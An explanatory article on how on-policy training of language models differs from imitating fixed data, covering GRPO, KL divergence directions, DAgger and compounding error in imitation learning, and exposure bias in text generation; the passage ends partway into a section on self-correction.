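# What on-policy training teaches models that imitating fixed data cannot

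## Two ways to train a model: on its own outputs or on a fixed dataset

On-policy training uses text or actions that the model has just produced. Off-policy training uses material from elsewhere, usually a dataset that people or another model wrote beforehand. The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. The distinction matters for language models because developers now train most of them with some mixture of the two.

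A language model begins with pretraining, in which a neural network processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict, at each point, the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). This stage is off-policy because the text comes from outside the model. Post-training then turns the predictor into something people can use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into three kinds of optimisation. Instruction tuning gives the model example answers to imitate. Preference tuning moves it towards answers that people, or a model standing in for them, rate more highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has it attempt problems whose answers a program can check. Instruction tuning is normally off-policy, reinforcement learning is normally on-policy, and preference tuning can be either.

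### Policies, rollouts and prefixes

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action in a given situation. For a kart in a racing game, the situation is the picture on the screen and the action is a position of the steering stick. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, carry the vocabulary over to text. The situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, which together form the prefix, and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is then a product of single steps:

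π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here π is the policy and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the answer. To generate text, a program samples one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats. The complete sequence is called a rollout.

Each token the model writes becomes part of the prefix for the next one, so an odd token early on can lead to a situation the model would otherwise never have met. In pretraining, the next prefix comes from the document regardless of what the model predicts.

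### One prompt, two updates

A dataset might pair the prompt "What is 17 × 6?" with the answer "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, so 102".

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual way to imitate a dataset, feeds the model the prompt and this answer together. At every position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, given the dataset's tokens up to that point. The training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the dataset's actual next token and adds it to the loss. A probability of 0.6 for "42" adds 0.51, while a probability of 0.05 would add 3.0. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the total loss, which makes the dataset's tokens more likely.

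A model writes nothing while it trains on a fixed dataset. Suppose it tends to produce "7 × 6 = 48", and the dataset contains "7 × 6 = 42". The update raises the probability of "42", which takes some probability away from "48" because probabilities must sum to one. But no example shows the model how to continue after it has written "48".

In an on-policy update on the same prompt, the model first writes its own answers. Under GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, it writes a group of them, say four. One reaches the correct result, 102, and the other three are wrong, including one that reads "7 × 6 = 48, so 108". A checking program gives the correct answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.25, from each answer's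 reward. The result, called the answer's advantage, is +0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. For each answer, the training program computes the parameter change that would make that answer more likely and multiplies it by the advantage. It then applies the sum of these changes to the model, which makes the correct answer's tokens more likely and the wrong answers' tokens less likely. The program discards all four answers, and the next update starts with new ones from the slightly changed model.

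The SFT update carried more information about how to do the sum, since every token of a worked solution was a target. The on-policy update carried only one bit per attempt, but the attempts were ones this model actually makes. If the model had mistakenly written "48" in one attempt, corrected it and still reached 102, the update would have made that recovery more likely too. This is why on-policy data is relevant to compounding error, the tendency of one mistake to lead to situations where further mistakes are more likely.

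One drawback is that if all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that step (the same happens if all four are right). According to Zhao and colleagues, the general trade-off is that outside data can introduce behaviour the model would not reliably produce unaided, while training on its own rollouts can correct how it behaves in the situations it gets into.

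### Who wrote the data, and whether collection continues

Training is on-policy when the model being trained produces the training sequences, and off-policy when they come from another source. It is online when new samples keep arriving during training, and offline when the dataset is complete beforehand. Writers often use "on-policy" and "online" interchangeably, but training is online and off-policy if a weaker model trains on new answers that a stronger model keeps writing.

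Data can be on-policy to different degrees. Suppose a developer samples answers from a model once, before training, and then trains the model on them for a week. The data are on-policy at the first update, but after a thousand updates the model behaves differently from the version that produced them.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared four training setups, ranging from off-policy to on-policy, using models of up to eight billion parameters. In the most off-policy setup, a different and much larger model wrote the training answers. In the second, the model's own starting version wrote the answers, and the researchers kept the correct ones. In the third, the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, or pass through the prompts. In the most on-policy setup, it wrote new answers at every update.

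Lanchantin and colleagues made the same scale adjustable with a single number, s. One copy of the model writes answers while another trains, and after every s updates the trained parameters are copied to the one that writes. Training is fully online at s = 1, while at s = ∞ the copy that writes never changes. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, a loss that works on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and tested it on Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Before this training, the model solved 47.4%. Training with s = ∞ raised that to 53.7%, and s = 100 raised it to 58.9%. Copying the parameters after every update did no better than copying them after every hundred. This is one small model on one kind of task, but it suggests that samples can get fairly stale before the results get worse.

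### Two directions of KL divergence

Much of the theory about on-policy data rests on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over possible answers z,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) · ln( P(z) / Q(z) )

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over answers drawn from P, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under P than under Q. It is measured in nats, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value.

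Say the prompt is "Which pet should I get?", and half the answers in a dataset are "cat" and half "dog". A model answers "cat" 90% of the time. With the data first, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), about 0.51 nats. With the model first it is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.37. Less balanced cases pull the two further apart:

| Data (cat / dog) | Model (cat / dog) | KL(data‖model) | KL(model‖data) |
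|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 90 / 10 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 50 / 50 | 99 / 1 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 99 / 1 | 50 / 50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the middle row, the model almost never answers "dog". Because "dog" makes up half the dataset, KL(data‖model) is high, and it would grow without limit as the model's probability for "dog" approached zero. KL(model‖data) cannot exceed 0.69 here, because nearly everything the model writes is common in the data. In the bottom row, the model often gives an answer that almost never appears in the data, so KL(model‖data) is the larger number.

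Forward KL, KL(data‖model), is called mass-covering because it penalises a model for leaving out anything in the data. Reverse KL, KL(model‖data), is called mode-seeking because a model can score well on it by producing only one common kind of answer. With two possible answers, a model could match the data exactly and bring both to zero. The direction matters when the model can't match the data exactly or training stops before it does, which is normal with real text.

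Imitation minimises the forward KL, KL(data‖model), as Lambert derives in *Lecture 7*. The SFT loss, averaged over the dataset, equals the dataset's entropy (a measure of how varied the answers are) plus the forward KL. For the 90/10 model above, the average loss is (0.105 + 2.303) / 2 = 1.204 nats. Subtracting the fifty-fifty dataset's entropy of 0.693 leaves the 0.51 in the table. Training cannot change the dataset's entropy, so it can lower the loss only by lowering the forward KL.

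On-policy training averages over answers drawn from the model, so the model comes first in the KL divergence. In on-policy distillation, where a stronger teacher model scores every token that a student model writes, the loss is usually the reverse KL, KL(student‖teacher). The standard objective in reinforcement learning is the average reward minus β times the KL from the model to its own starting point, where β sets how strongly training discourages drift. Chen and colleagues review the known result that maximising this objective amounts to minimising KL(model‖target), where the target is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled to sum to one. Nobody writes this target out as a dataset. If the starting model is right half the time, correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0 and β is 0.5, the target is right 88% of the time.

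On-policy data and reverse KL are less closely linked than this may suggest. Many developers drop the drift penalty, and then many policies earn full reward. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves, for a simplified setting with right-or-wrong rewards, that training still ends at the fully rewarded policy nearest to the starting one, again with the trained model first in the KL. In distillation, the trainer can compute either direction of KL on text the student wrote, because the teacher can supply its whole next-token distribution for each prefix. Chen and colleagues also show that which direction preserves more old abilities depends on the shape of the starting model's distribution, even though the nickname "mode-seeking" suggests that reverse KL would lose them.

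### What on-policy methods bundle together

Switching from SFT to GRPO on the arithmetic prompt changed three things at once.

Switching from SFT to GRPO changed the prefixes the model trained on from the dataset's to its own. It also replaced a target for every token with a single score for the whole answer. Other methods use a preference between two answers or a teacher's score on each token. GRPO also directly makes particular bad answers less likely, whereas SFT lowers the probability of alternatives to its targets only as a side effect.

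None of the three requires the others. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts the preference-tuning methods then in use partly by whether they sample from the current model and partly by whether they train it to make some answers less likely, and gives examples of every combination. Ordinary DPO trains the model to make the worse answer in each pair less likely, without drawing new samples. ReST draws samples from the model and trains it to imitate the best ones, but doesn't train it to make any answer less likely.

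Shenfeld and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of four training methods on science questions. GRPO samples answers from the model and lowers the probability of the wrong ones. A simplified variant also samples from the model but ignores wrong answers, which amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. SimPO, a relative of DPO, lowers the probability of wrong answers from a fixed set that another model wrote. Plain SFT neither samples from the model nor trains against wrong answers. If the two sampling methods behave alike and differ from the two fixed-data methods, the prefixes are the likelier cause. If GRPO and SimPO instead behave alike and differ from the other two, the likelier cause is training against wrong answers.

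Few experiments isolate one ingredient that cleanly. When reinforcement learning produces a result that fine-tuning does not, any of the three ingredients could usually explain the difference. Sometimes there is a fourth possible explanation, because the two models may have had different amounts of training. So the question for each case is which of the three ingredients the experimenters varied while holding the others fixed.

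### The hypothesis about self-models

The arguments so far have been that a model becomes more skilled by practising on its own rollouts, where it encounters its own mistakes. A bolder hypothesis is that this training may also change what the model represents about itself. A pretrained model predicts text it cannot influence, so its training doesn't reward it for modelling its own behaviour or for treating its own words differently from anyone else's. Training on its own outputs would give it a reason to do both. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) argues roughly that once a model's outputs return as its inputs, it can benefit from detecting that it is the author. For instance, it can commit to one continuation where a model that only predicts would have to spread probability over several.

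The idea grew out of the "simulator" view of language models. In *Simulators*, Janus (2022) argued that a pretrained model resembles a law of physics more than an agent, because it can simulate any number of characters without being any of them. Janus also argued that because the model "does not generate rollouts during training", it has no occasion to form preferences about the effects of its outputs. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) developed the view with a game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object need not settle on one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and it may name a different object if the player regenerates the final reveal. On this account, a base model, which has only been pretrained, has no voice of its own behind the characters.

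*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, had already considered what happens when a model's outputs feed back into training. Pretraining does this slowly and imperfectly, because text that models write ends up on the internet and in the training data of their successors. The essay predicts that tighter feedback loops will make models more self-aware, but labels this prediction speculative.

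There are three reasons to doubt the hypothesis. First, an incentive to track who wrote a text does not guarantee that a model learns to do so. The GRPO update on 17 × 6 raises the probability of a correct answer's tokens whether or not anything in the network represents who wrote them. Second, fixed data might teach the same thing through description, since a model can learn facts about language models from documents. Third, G. and Lindsey themselves report that SFT and DPO on fixed data were enough to produce one form of self-recognition. A fair test would train two models with the same feedback and the same treatment of bad answers, one on its own samples and the other on samples from another source, and compare how they handle text they wrote themselves.

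## Learning to drive in a racing game: how small errors compound

In control problems, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations is called behaviour cloning. The learner trains on recorded situations to predict the action an expert took in each. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a small error rate in this training can lead to total error that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner drives, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the learner gets into.

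DAgger changes only the source of the situations used in behaviour cloning, which separates this ingredient of on-policy training from the other two. It still trains on the expert's action in every situation, with the same loss and no extra penalty for bad actions.

### The two games

In Super Tux Kart, a racing game similar to Mario Kart, the kart moved at a fixed speed and the learner controlled only the steering. Five times a second, it chose a steering value between −1 and 1 by computing a weighted sum of the colour values in a picture shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. The track floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point, and the game then returned it to the centre of the track. The learner imitated a human expert's steering. Each lap gave about 1,000 examples, and DAgger ran for 20 iterations of one lap each.

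Plain imitation did not improve as Ross and colleagues added laps. They explain that the expert's laps were nearly all alike, so more laps gave the learner no examples of recovering from a mistake. SMILe, an earlier method that mixes successive policies at random, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 iterations. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 iterations and never fell after 15.

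In Super Mario Bros., the learner pressed some combination of four buttons (left, right, jump and speed). The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact result of each action. Each iteration added 5,000 examples. Performance was the average distance Mario covered on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

Plain imitation stopped improving here too. The planner always jumps well before it reaches an obstacle, so its demonstrations contain no pictures of Mario pressed up against one. The imitator often got stuck in that position. DAgger's learner also got stuck in early iterations, but the planner labelled those pictures, and later policies learned to get free. They covered 2,980 units on average.

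A variant in which the planner kept control of some steps, with a probability that halved at each iteration, reached 3,030. The difference is slight, but Ross and colleagues plausibly suggest that the planner's occasional help made the data more varied by freeing Mario when he got stuck. Without that help, the learner would fill the early dataset with near-identical images of him in one place.

In a third test, which was closer to text, a classifier read handwritten words letter by letter, using its prediction for the previous letter as an extra input. It got 83.6% of letters right when it was trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when it was trained with DAgger. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82%, so there was little to gain from this input.

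### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a wrong action in a situation from the expert's runs, and let T be the number of steps. Suppose that one error puts a car off the road for good, and that each step off the road costs 1. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short derivation for this case. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the car then pays for that step and all the remaining ones, T − t + 1 in total. The expected cost is therefore

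Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1), summed from t = 1 to T,

which is close to εT²/2 as long as εT is small. Each of the T steps has roughly an ε chance of ending the drive, and an ended drive costs about T/2 on average. If the car instead gets back on the road after one step, each error costs 1 and the total is εT. With ε = 0.001:

| Steps | Off the road for good | Back after one step |
|---|---|---|
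| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1.0 |

Doubling the drive from 100 steps to 200 almost quadruples the loss in the middle column. The growth slows on longer drives because the loss can't exceed the number of steps, T.

Ross and Bagnell proved that, in general, behaviour cloning's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most εT² when the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. On some tasks the gap does grow at that rate, so proving a slower rate requires further assumptions about the task.

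Ross and colleagues derive the better, linear bound by assuming that the expert can recover from a mistake with little added cost. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof compares a series of drives. The expert drives the whole of the first, the learner drives the first step of the second and the first two steps of the third, and so on until the learner drives the whole way. Each drive differs from the previous one only in who controls a single step. The probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at that step averages ε across the series, and a disagreement adds at most u. Adding up the T differences gives an extra cost of at most uTε.

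Unlike the earlier ε, this one is the error rate in situations that the learner reaches. A kart that errs once in a thousand pictures from the expert's laps might err half the time at the edge of the track. So the linear bound requires both a task in which mistakes are repairable (a small u) and a learner that can repair them. Behaviour cloning doesn't ensure that the learner can repair its mistakes, even when the task allows it.

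### How DAgger works

1. Start with an empty dataset.
2. Let the expert drive, record each situation with the expert's action, and train a first policy on these pairs. So far this is behaviour cloning.
3. Let the current policy drive.
4. Have the expert label every situation that came up with the action it would have taken.
5. Add these pairs to the dataset and keep all the old ones.
6. Train a new policy on the whole dataset.
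7. Repeat steps 3 to 6, then return the policy that does best in a validation test.

In the variant that helped in Mario, a weighted random choice determines whether the policy or the expert acts at each moment of step 3. DAgger collects situations on-policy, but the actions it learns to imitate are always the expert's. Because it keeps all its data, much of that data comes from older versions of the policy.

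It isn't obvious that this procedure should settle down, because retraining changes the policy, which changes the situations it must handle. Ross and colleagues address this using the idea of regret from online learning, in which an algorithm chooses a policy each round and only then receives the loss for that round. Regret is the average loss of the policies it chose, minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's regret shrinks to zero as the rounds go on.

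In DAgger, the loss in round i is the error of policy i in the situations that policy i reached. Leaving aside any steps the expert took over, a no-regret algorithm guarantees that

average error of the policies, each on its own situations ≤ ε_N + γ_N

where ε_N is the error of the best single policy on everything collected in N rounds, and γ_N is the regret. At least one policy must do as well as the average. That policy has a low error rate in situations it reaches itself, which is what the linear bound requires. Retraining on all past data is a no-regret strategy if the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, roughly speaking). The number of rounds needed then grows roughly in proportion to uT.

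No-regret learning does not make ε_N small. If no available policy can imitate the expert in all the situations collected, the guarantee is weak. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise notes that DAgger's bounds depend on the loss achievable in the states the learner visits.

### Worst cases where querying the expert does not help

The bounds so far take an error rate as given. Rajaraman and colleagues instead studied what any method can achieve with n demonstrations of T steps each, in an environment with S states. They proved that every method falls short of the expert by at least the order of ST²/n in some environment, even if the learner may query the expert during n runs of its own. Behaviour cloning already achieves this order when the expert is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same situation, so DAgger can't improve on behaviour cloning's order in the worst case.

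*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains the construction. At each step, the learner has about an S/n chance of being somewhere it has never seen the expert act. There it has to guess, and a wrong guess spoils the rest of the run. The chance that the run is spoiled by step t is about St/n, and summing over T steps gives a total on the order of ST²/n. Expert labels from after the error come too late for that run, and they don't cover the places where later runs will go wrong.

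Under extra assumptions, error can grow more slowly than T². The same paper shows that the growth falls to T^1.5 if the learner knows exactly how the environment responds to each action, and that this is the best possible rate for environments with three or more states. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, restored Ross's assumption that mistakes are easy to repair. They found that interaction then does help, reducing T² to uT for learners that need a separate rule for every step.

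### When fixed demonstrations are enough

The older analysis of behaviour cloning counts how often the learner's action differs from the expert's. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed log loss instead, the same negative-logarithm loss that SFT uses. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner falls short of a deterministic expert by at most

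8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear in the bound. With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of R for a task of any length.

The proof considers whole runs. Until the learner first departs from the expert, both face the same situations, so the chance of any departure during a run is the same whichever is driving. Training on the expert's runs can therefore limit this chance directly, and a run with a departure loses at most R. In the car example, ε stayed at 0.001 as the task got longer, so the chance of at least one error rose from about 10% at 100 steps to 18% at 200. Foster and colleagues show that, under their conditions, the demonstrations give the same upper limit on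 this chance for long and short runs.

There are four conditions:

- The learner's set of policies contains the expert.
- The learner shares its parameters across steps, as a transformer does. With a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| grows with the length of the task and so does the bound.
- The total reward stays bounded as runs get longer. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall can grow linearly.
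- The expert is deterministic. With a random expert the shortfall shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² if every step earns reward.

Foster and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. When each step can earn a reward of up to 1, even an interactive learner can't guarantee a shortfall smaller than order T/n in an environment with just two states and easily repaired mistakes.

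In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, the shortfall did not increase significantly with longer runs. It did increase with length on a language-like task, closing a string of open brackets in the right order. They link this increase to the first condition, since longer strings need a more complex expert.

None of this contradicts the kart result. Ross's kart learner computed its steering as a weighted sum of pixels, which could hardly reproduce a human driver, and it trained with squared error on a continuous steering value.

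Interaction can also help for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated rule, but the second step allows an easy correction. A learner with fixed data has to master the complicated rule. DAgger can get the first step wrong, learn the correction and match the expert's reward after a few runs. In another example, a state that the expert never visits reveals which policy the expert is following. A learner that deliberately goes there does far better, but DAgger doesn't benefit because it doesn't explore on purpose. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that both examples are somewhat contrived.

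On-policy training has a more practical advantage when labels are expensive. Foster's results count whole demonstrations, while Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single labels. Their version of DAgger asks the expert about only one situation per run. If each of these labels costs C times as much as one in an ordinary demonstration, their method has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u, where R is the total reward and u is the reward lost in repairing a mistake. With R = 100 and u = 2, C would have to be well below 50. In tests on four simulated robots, the method matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier ones.

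### Learners that cannot copy the expert

The first of Foster's conditions is probably the least realistic. A small model may be unable to reproduce a large one's behaviour exactly, however many demonstrations it gets. Theorists call this misspecification. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that it brings back the length penalty. They use squared Hellinger distance to measure how far the learner's distribution over whole sequences is from the expert's. If the best available model is at distance d, next-token training can produce one at a distance of order d times T.

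The data contain enough information to do better, but it is hard to extract. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step incurs an error factor of order T in the worst case, even with the losses used in interactive imitation. For a simplified class of language models, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can entirely remove the dependence on length, under a standard assumption from cryptography. So collecting labels on the learner's own states cannot always compensate for a model that is too weak.

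However, matching the expert's whole distribution may be the wrong goal for such a model. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* that a learner that can't avoid all mistakes has to interact with its environment to find out which ones are serious. A kart that can't take every bend perfectly should make its errors where the track is wide, but the expert's steering labels alone don't show which errors are harmless and which are fatal.

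### Continuous actions, and recovery without the learner's own mistakes

A language model can choose exactly the same token as its teacher, but steering is continuous, so a kart that steers 0.301 instead of 0.300 has already departed from the expert. The argument from whole runs therefore no longer applies. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors in this setting can grow exponentially with the length of the task. A deviation of 0.001 that grew by 10% a step would reach about 14 after 100 steps.

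Errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems, where the effect of any disturbance dies away. In one construction, the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which of two systems it is in, and any smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert well will destabilise one of them. In unstable systems, no method that learns only from the expert's runs can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

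Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, found two alternatives to DAgger that need no runs by the learner. If the system is stable on its own, the learner can choose several actions at a time and carry them out without checking its state in between, which keeps small errors from feeding back into its decisions. If the system isn't stable, researchers can add random noise to the expert's actions while recording some of the demonstrations. The expert then has to correct small deviations, and the recordings show how. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as the interactive methods. On a humanoid robot, DAgger could do worse than noise because the learner's own runs were so poor.

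*Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) investigates whether recovery examples can come from existing demonstrations, without new runs.

Given this work, the kart experiment supports a narrower claim, that the learner needed to see recoveries and its own mistakes were one source of them. Noise works when it leads to the same situations as the learner's errors. That is likely for small steering deviations but less likely for Mario, because a good planner that presses a few random buttons might seldom leave him stuck against a wall.

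### DAgger for software agents

Fifteen years after the kart experiment, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models that fix bugs in real code. Such an agent searches files, edits them and runs commands over many turns, so an early mistake can ruin everything after it. The students had four and eight billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. At each turn, either the student or the teacher was chosen at random to act, and the student's chance of being chosen rose as training went on. The teacher labelled every turn, whichever model had acted.

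On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the smaller student solved 27.3% after this training and 22.9% after fine-tuning on the teacher's own successful runs. For the larger student, the figures were 29.8% and 23.4%.

Li and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the smaller student to its teacher in situations the student had reached. During ordinary fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. After that low point, more teacher data made the student less like its teacher in these situations. With DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

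This comparison is less controlled than the kart one, because the fine-tuning data included only runs that passed the tests, while DAgger also used labels from failed runs. Purely on-policy data also did worse than alternating turns. When the student took every turn and the teacher only scored its tokens, the two students solved 23.4% and 26.2%. That method uses a different loss, which may account for part of the gap, but Li and colleagues also blame early student runs that make no progress, like Mario at the wall. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) avoids such runs by having the expert take over at a random turn. A similar handover in Li's experiments gave 24.5% and 27.3%, better than leaving the student alone but worse than alternating turns.

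## Text generators that never see their own mistakes in training

Language models mostly learn as in behaviour cloning, from situations that someone else created. In pretraining and SFT, every prefix comes from the dataset, a setup researchers call teacher forcing. When the model later generates text, the prefix contains its own tokens. Because of this mismatch, called exposure bias, mistakes may compound in text as they did on the race track.

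*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described the problem in the text generators of the time and proposed a solution.

### Scheduled sampling and its flaw

Scheduled sampling changes the model's input during training. At each prediction, the model receives the real previous word with probability q, and otherwise a word sampled from its own predictions. Teacher forcing is the case q = 1. Because an untrained model samples nonsense, q starts near 1 and falls as the model improves.

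Bengio and colleagues tested the method on captions for photographs. They trained on 75,000 images and scored the captions for 5,000 others by their overlap with human ones, using two standard measures:

| What the model read in training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Real words only | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Real words, with more and more of its own | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Real words, with more and more random ones | 29.2 | 90.9 |
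| Its own words only | 11.2 | 49.7 |

The method also won a public captioning challenge that year. But feeding the model random words instead of its own produced about a fifth of the gain on one measure and half on the other, so the gain did not come only from exposure to the model's own mistakes. Training the model only on its own words gave very poor results.

The flaw in scheduled sampling is that it keeps the original sentence as the target even after the model samples a different word, because unlike DAgger it has no expert to ask what should come next. Suppose the caption is "a brown dog sleeps" and the model samples "dog" as its second word. The target for the third word is still "dog", so the update makes "a dog dog" more likely.

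Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, worked out where this leads with unlimited data, using sequences of two symbols. Say half the data is "New York" and half is "Los Angeles". When the model samples the first word itself, that word has no connection to the second word of the training example. After a sampled "New", the target is "York" half the time and "Angeles" the other half. At q = 0.5, the best prediction for "York" after "New" is therefore

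0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75,

and a perfectly trained model would follow "New" with "Angeles" a quarter of the time. As q approaches zero, the best model ignores the first word altogether and only learns which words are common in each position. Teacher forcing doesn't have this problem, since its loss is lowest when the model matches the data. Huszár speculated that scheduled sampling did well on captions partly because training stopped before the model reached this bad optimum.

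### How much damage does exposure bias do?

A better caption score didn't prove that exposure bias had been hurting the captions. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure any damage directly in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. If a model's own prefixes are harmful, it should write better after prefixes from real text, and the advantage should grow with prefix length.

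Researchers trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 tokens of an article. The next 20 to 60 tokens came either from the real article or from the model, and in both cases the model then wrote 20 more. On automatic measures of quality and diversity, real prefixes improved the continuation by about 1% at most, and the advantage did not grow with longer prefixes. Human raters also saw a gap of about 1% in quality, and one of about 3% in how well the continuation fitted its context. The comparison of fit put the model's prefixes at a disadvantage, because they were worse text to fit.

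In another test, He and colleagues trained a small model on text from a larger one, so they knew the true probability of every next word. The small model's predictions were up to 3% further from the true probabilities after its own prefixes than after real ones, again with no upward trend. Shuffling the words of a real prefix increased the distance by almost 90%, but even then the damage faded as the model wrote more.

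These tests have a blind spot, which He and colleagues acknowledge. A model that ignored its prefix would pass them easily and write badly.

*Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) argued that "exposure bias" is a name for poor generalisation, judged by a standard other than likelihood that researchers usually leave unstated. Training on real prefixes follows from writing the probability of a sentence as a product with one factor per word and maximising the probability of the data. A model with enough capacity could match its training data perfectly this way. If Schmidt is right, remedies work by keeping the model from fitting its data too closely. The result with random words fits this reading, as does an experiment in which Bengio and colleagues trained a network to parse sentences. Scheduled sampling raised the network's score from 86.5 to 88.1, but they could not tell whether it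 had reduced overfitting or the mismatch.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with a particular loss, so the εT² bound from imitation theory also applies to teacher forcing.

To test whether errors accumulate, they had a small GPT-2 model continue 50-token openings up to a length of 512 tokens. A second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, served as the expert. At each position they measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions, with the expert's distribution first. If errors don't accumulate, the total over a text the model wrote should equal the text's length times the average error on real text. The excess, as a percentage of this figure, grew almost in proportion to length, so the total error grew almost quadratically.

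The excess also depended on how the program picked tokens. It was 61% when the program always took the most likely token, 39% when it sampled from the model's probabilities, and 25% when it sampled from a flattened version of them. Always taking the most likely token also produced the most repetitive text.

Even an excess of 61% is small compared with the worst case, in which the total for a 512-token text would be 512 times what it would be without accumulation. The expert's predictions may also be unreliable for strange, repetitive prefixes, since it was itself trained with teacher forcing. The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because He et al. used shorter texts, always generated them by sampling, and measured distances that have an upper limit, while the KL divergence used here has no upper limit.

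Recent work on longer tasks supports the idea that earlier errors make later ones more likely, though perhaps for another reason. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave chat models a list of words with a number for each. In each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers edited the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of earlier errors rose, and larger models were no less affected.

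Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will predict more errors when the preceding text is full of them. If so, the model is continuing a familiar pattern rather than failing because the input is unfamiliar, and training it on error-filled text might not help unless that text also shows the errors being corrected.

### Recovery when a model can only append

A popular argument that long outputs are hopeless assumes that the model never corrects itself, as Sinha and colleagues point out. Under that assumption, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, the chance of success falls below one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9% after 693.

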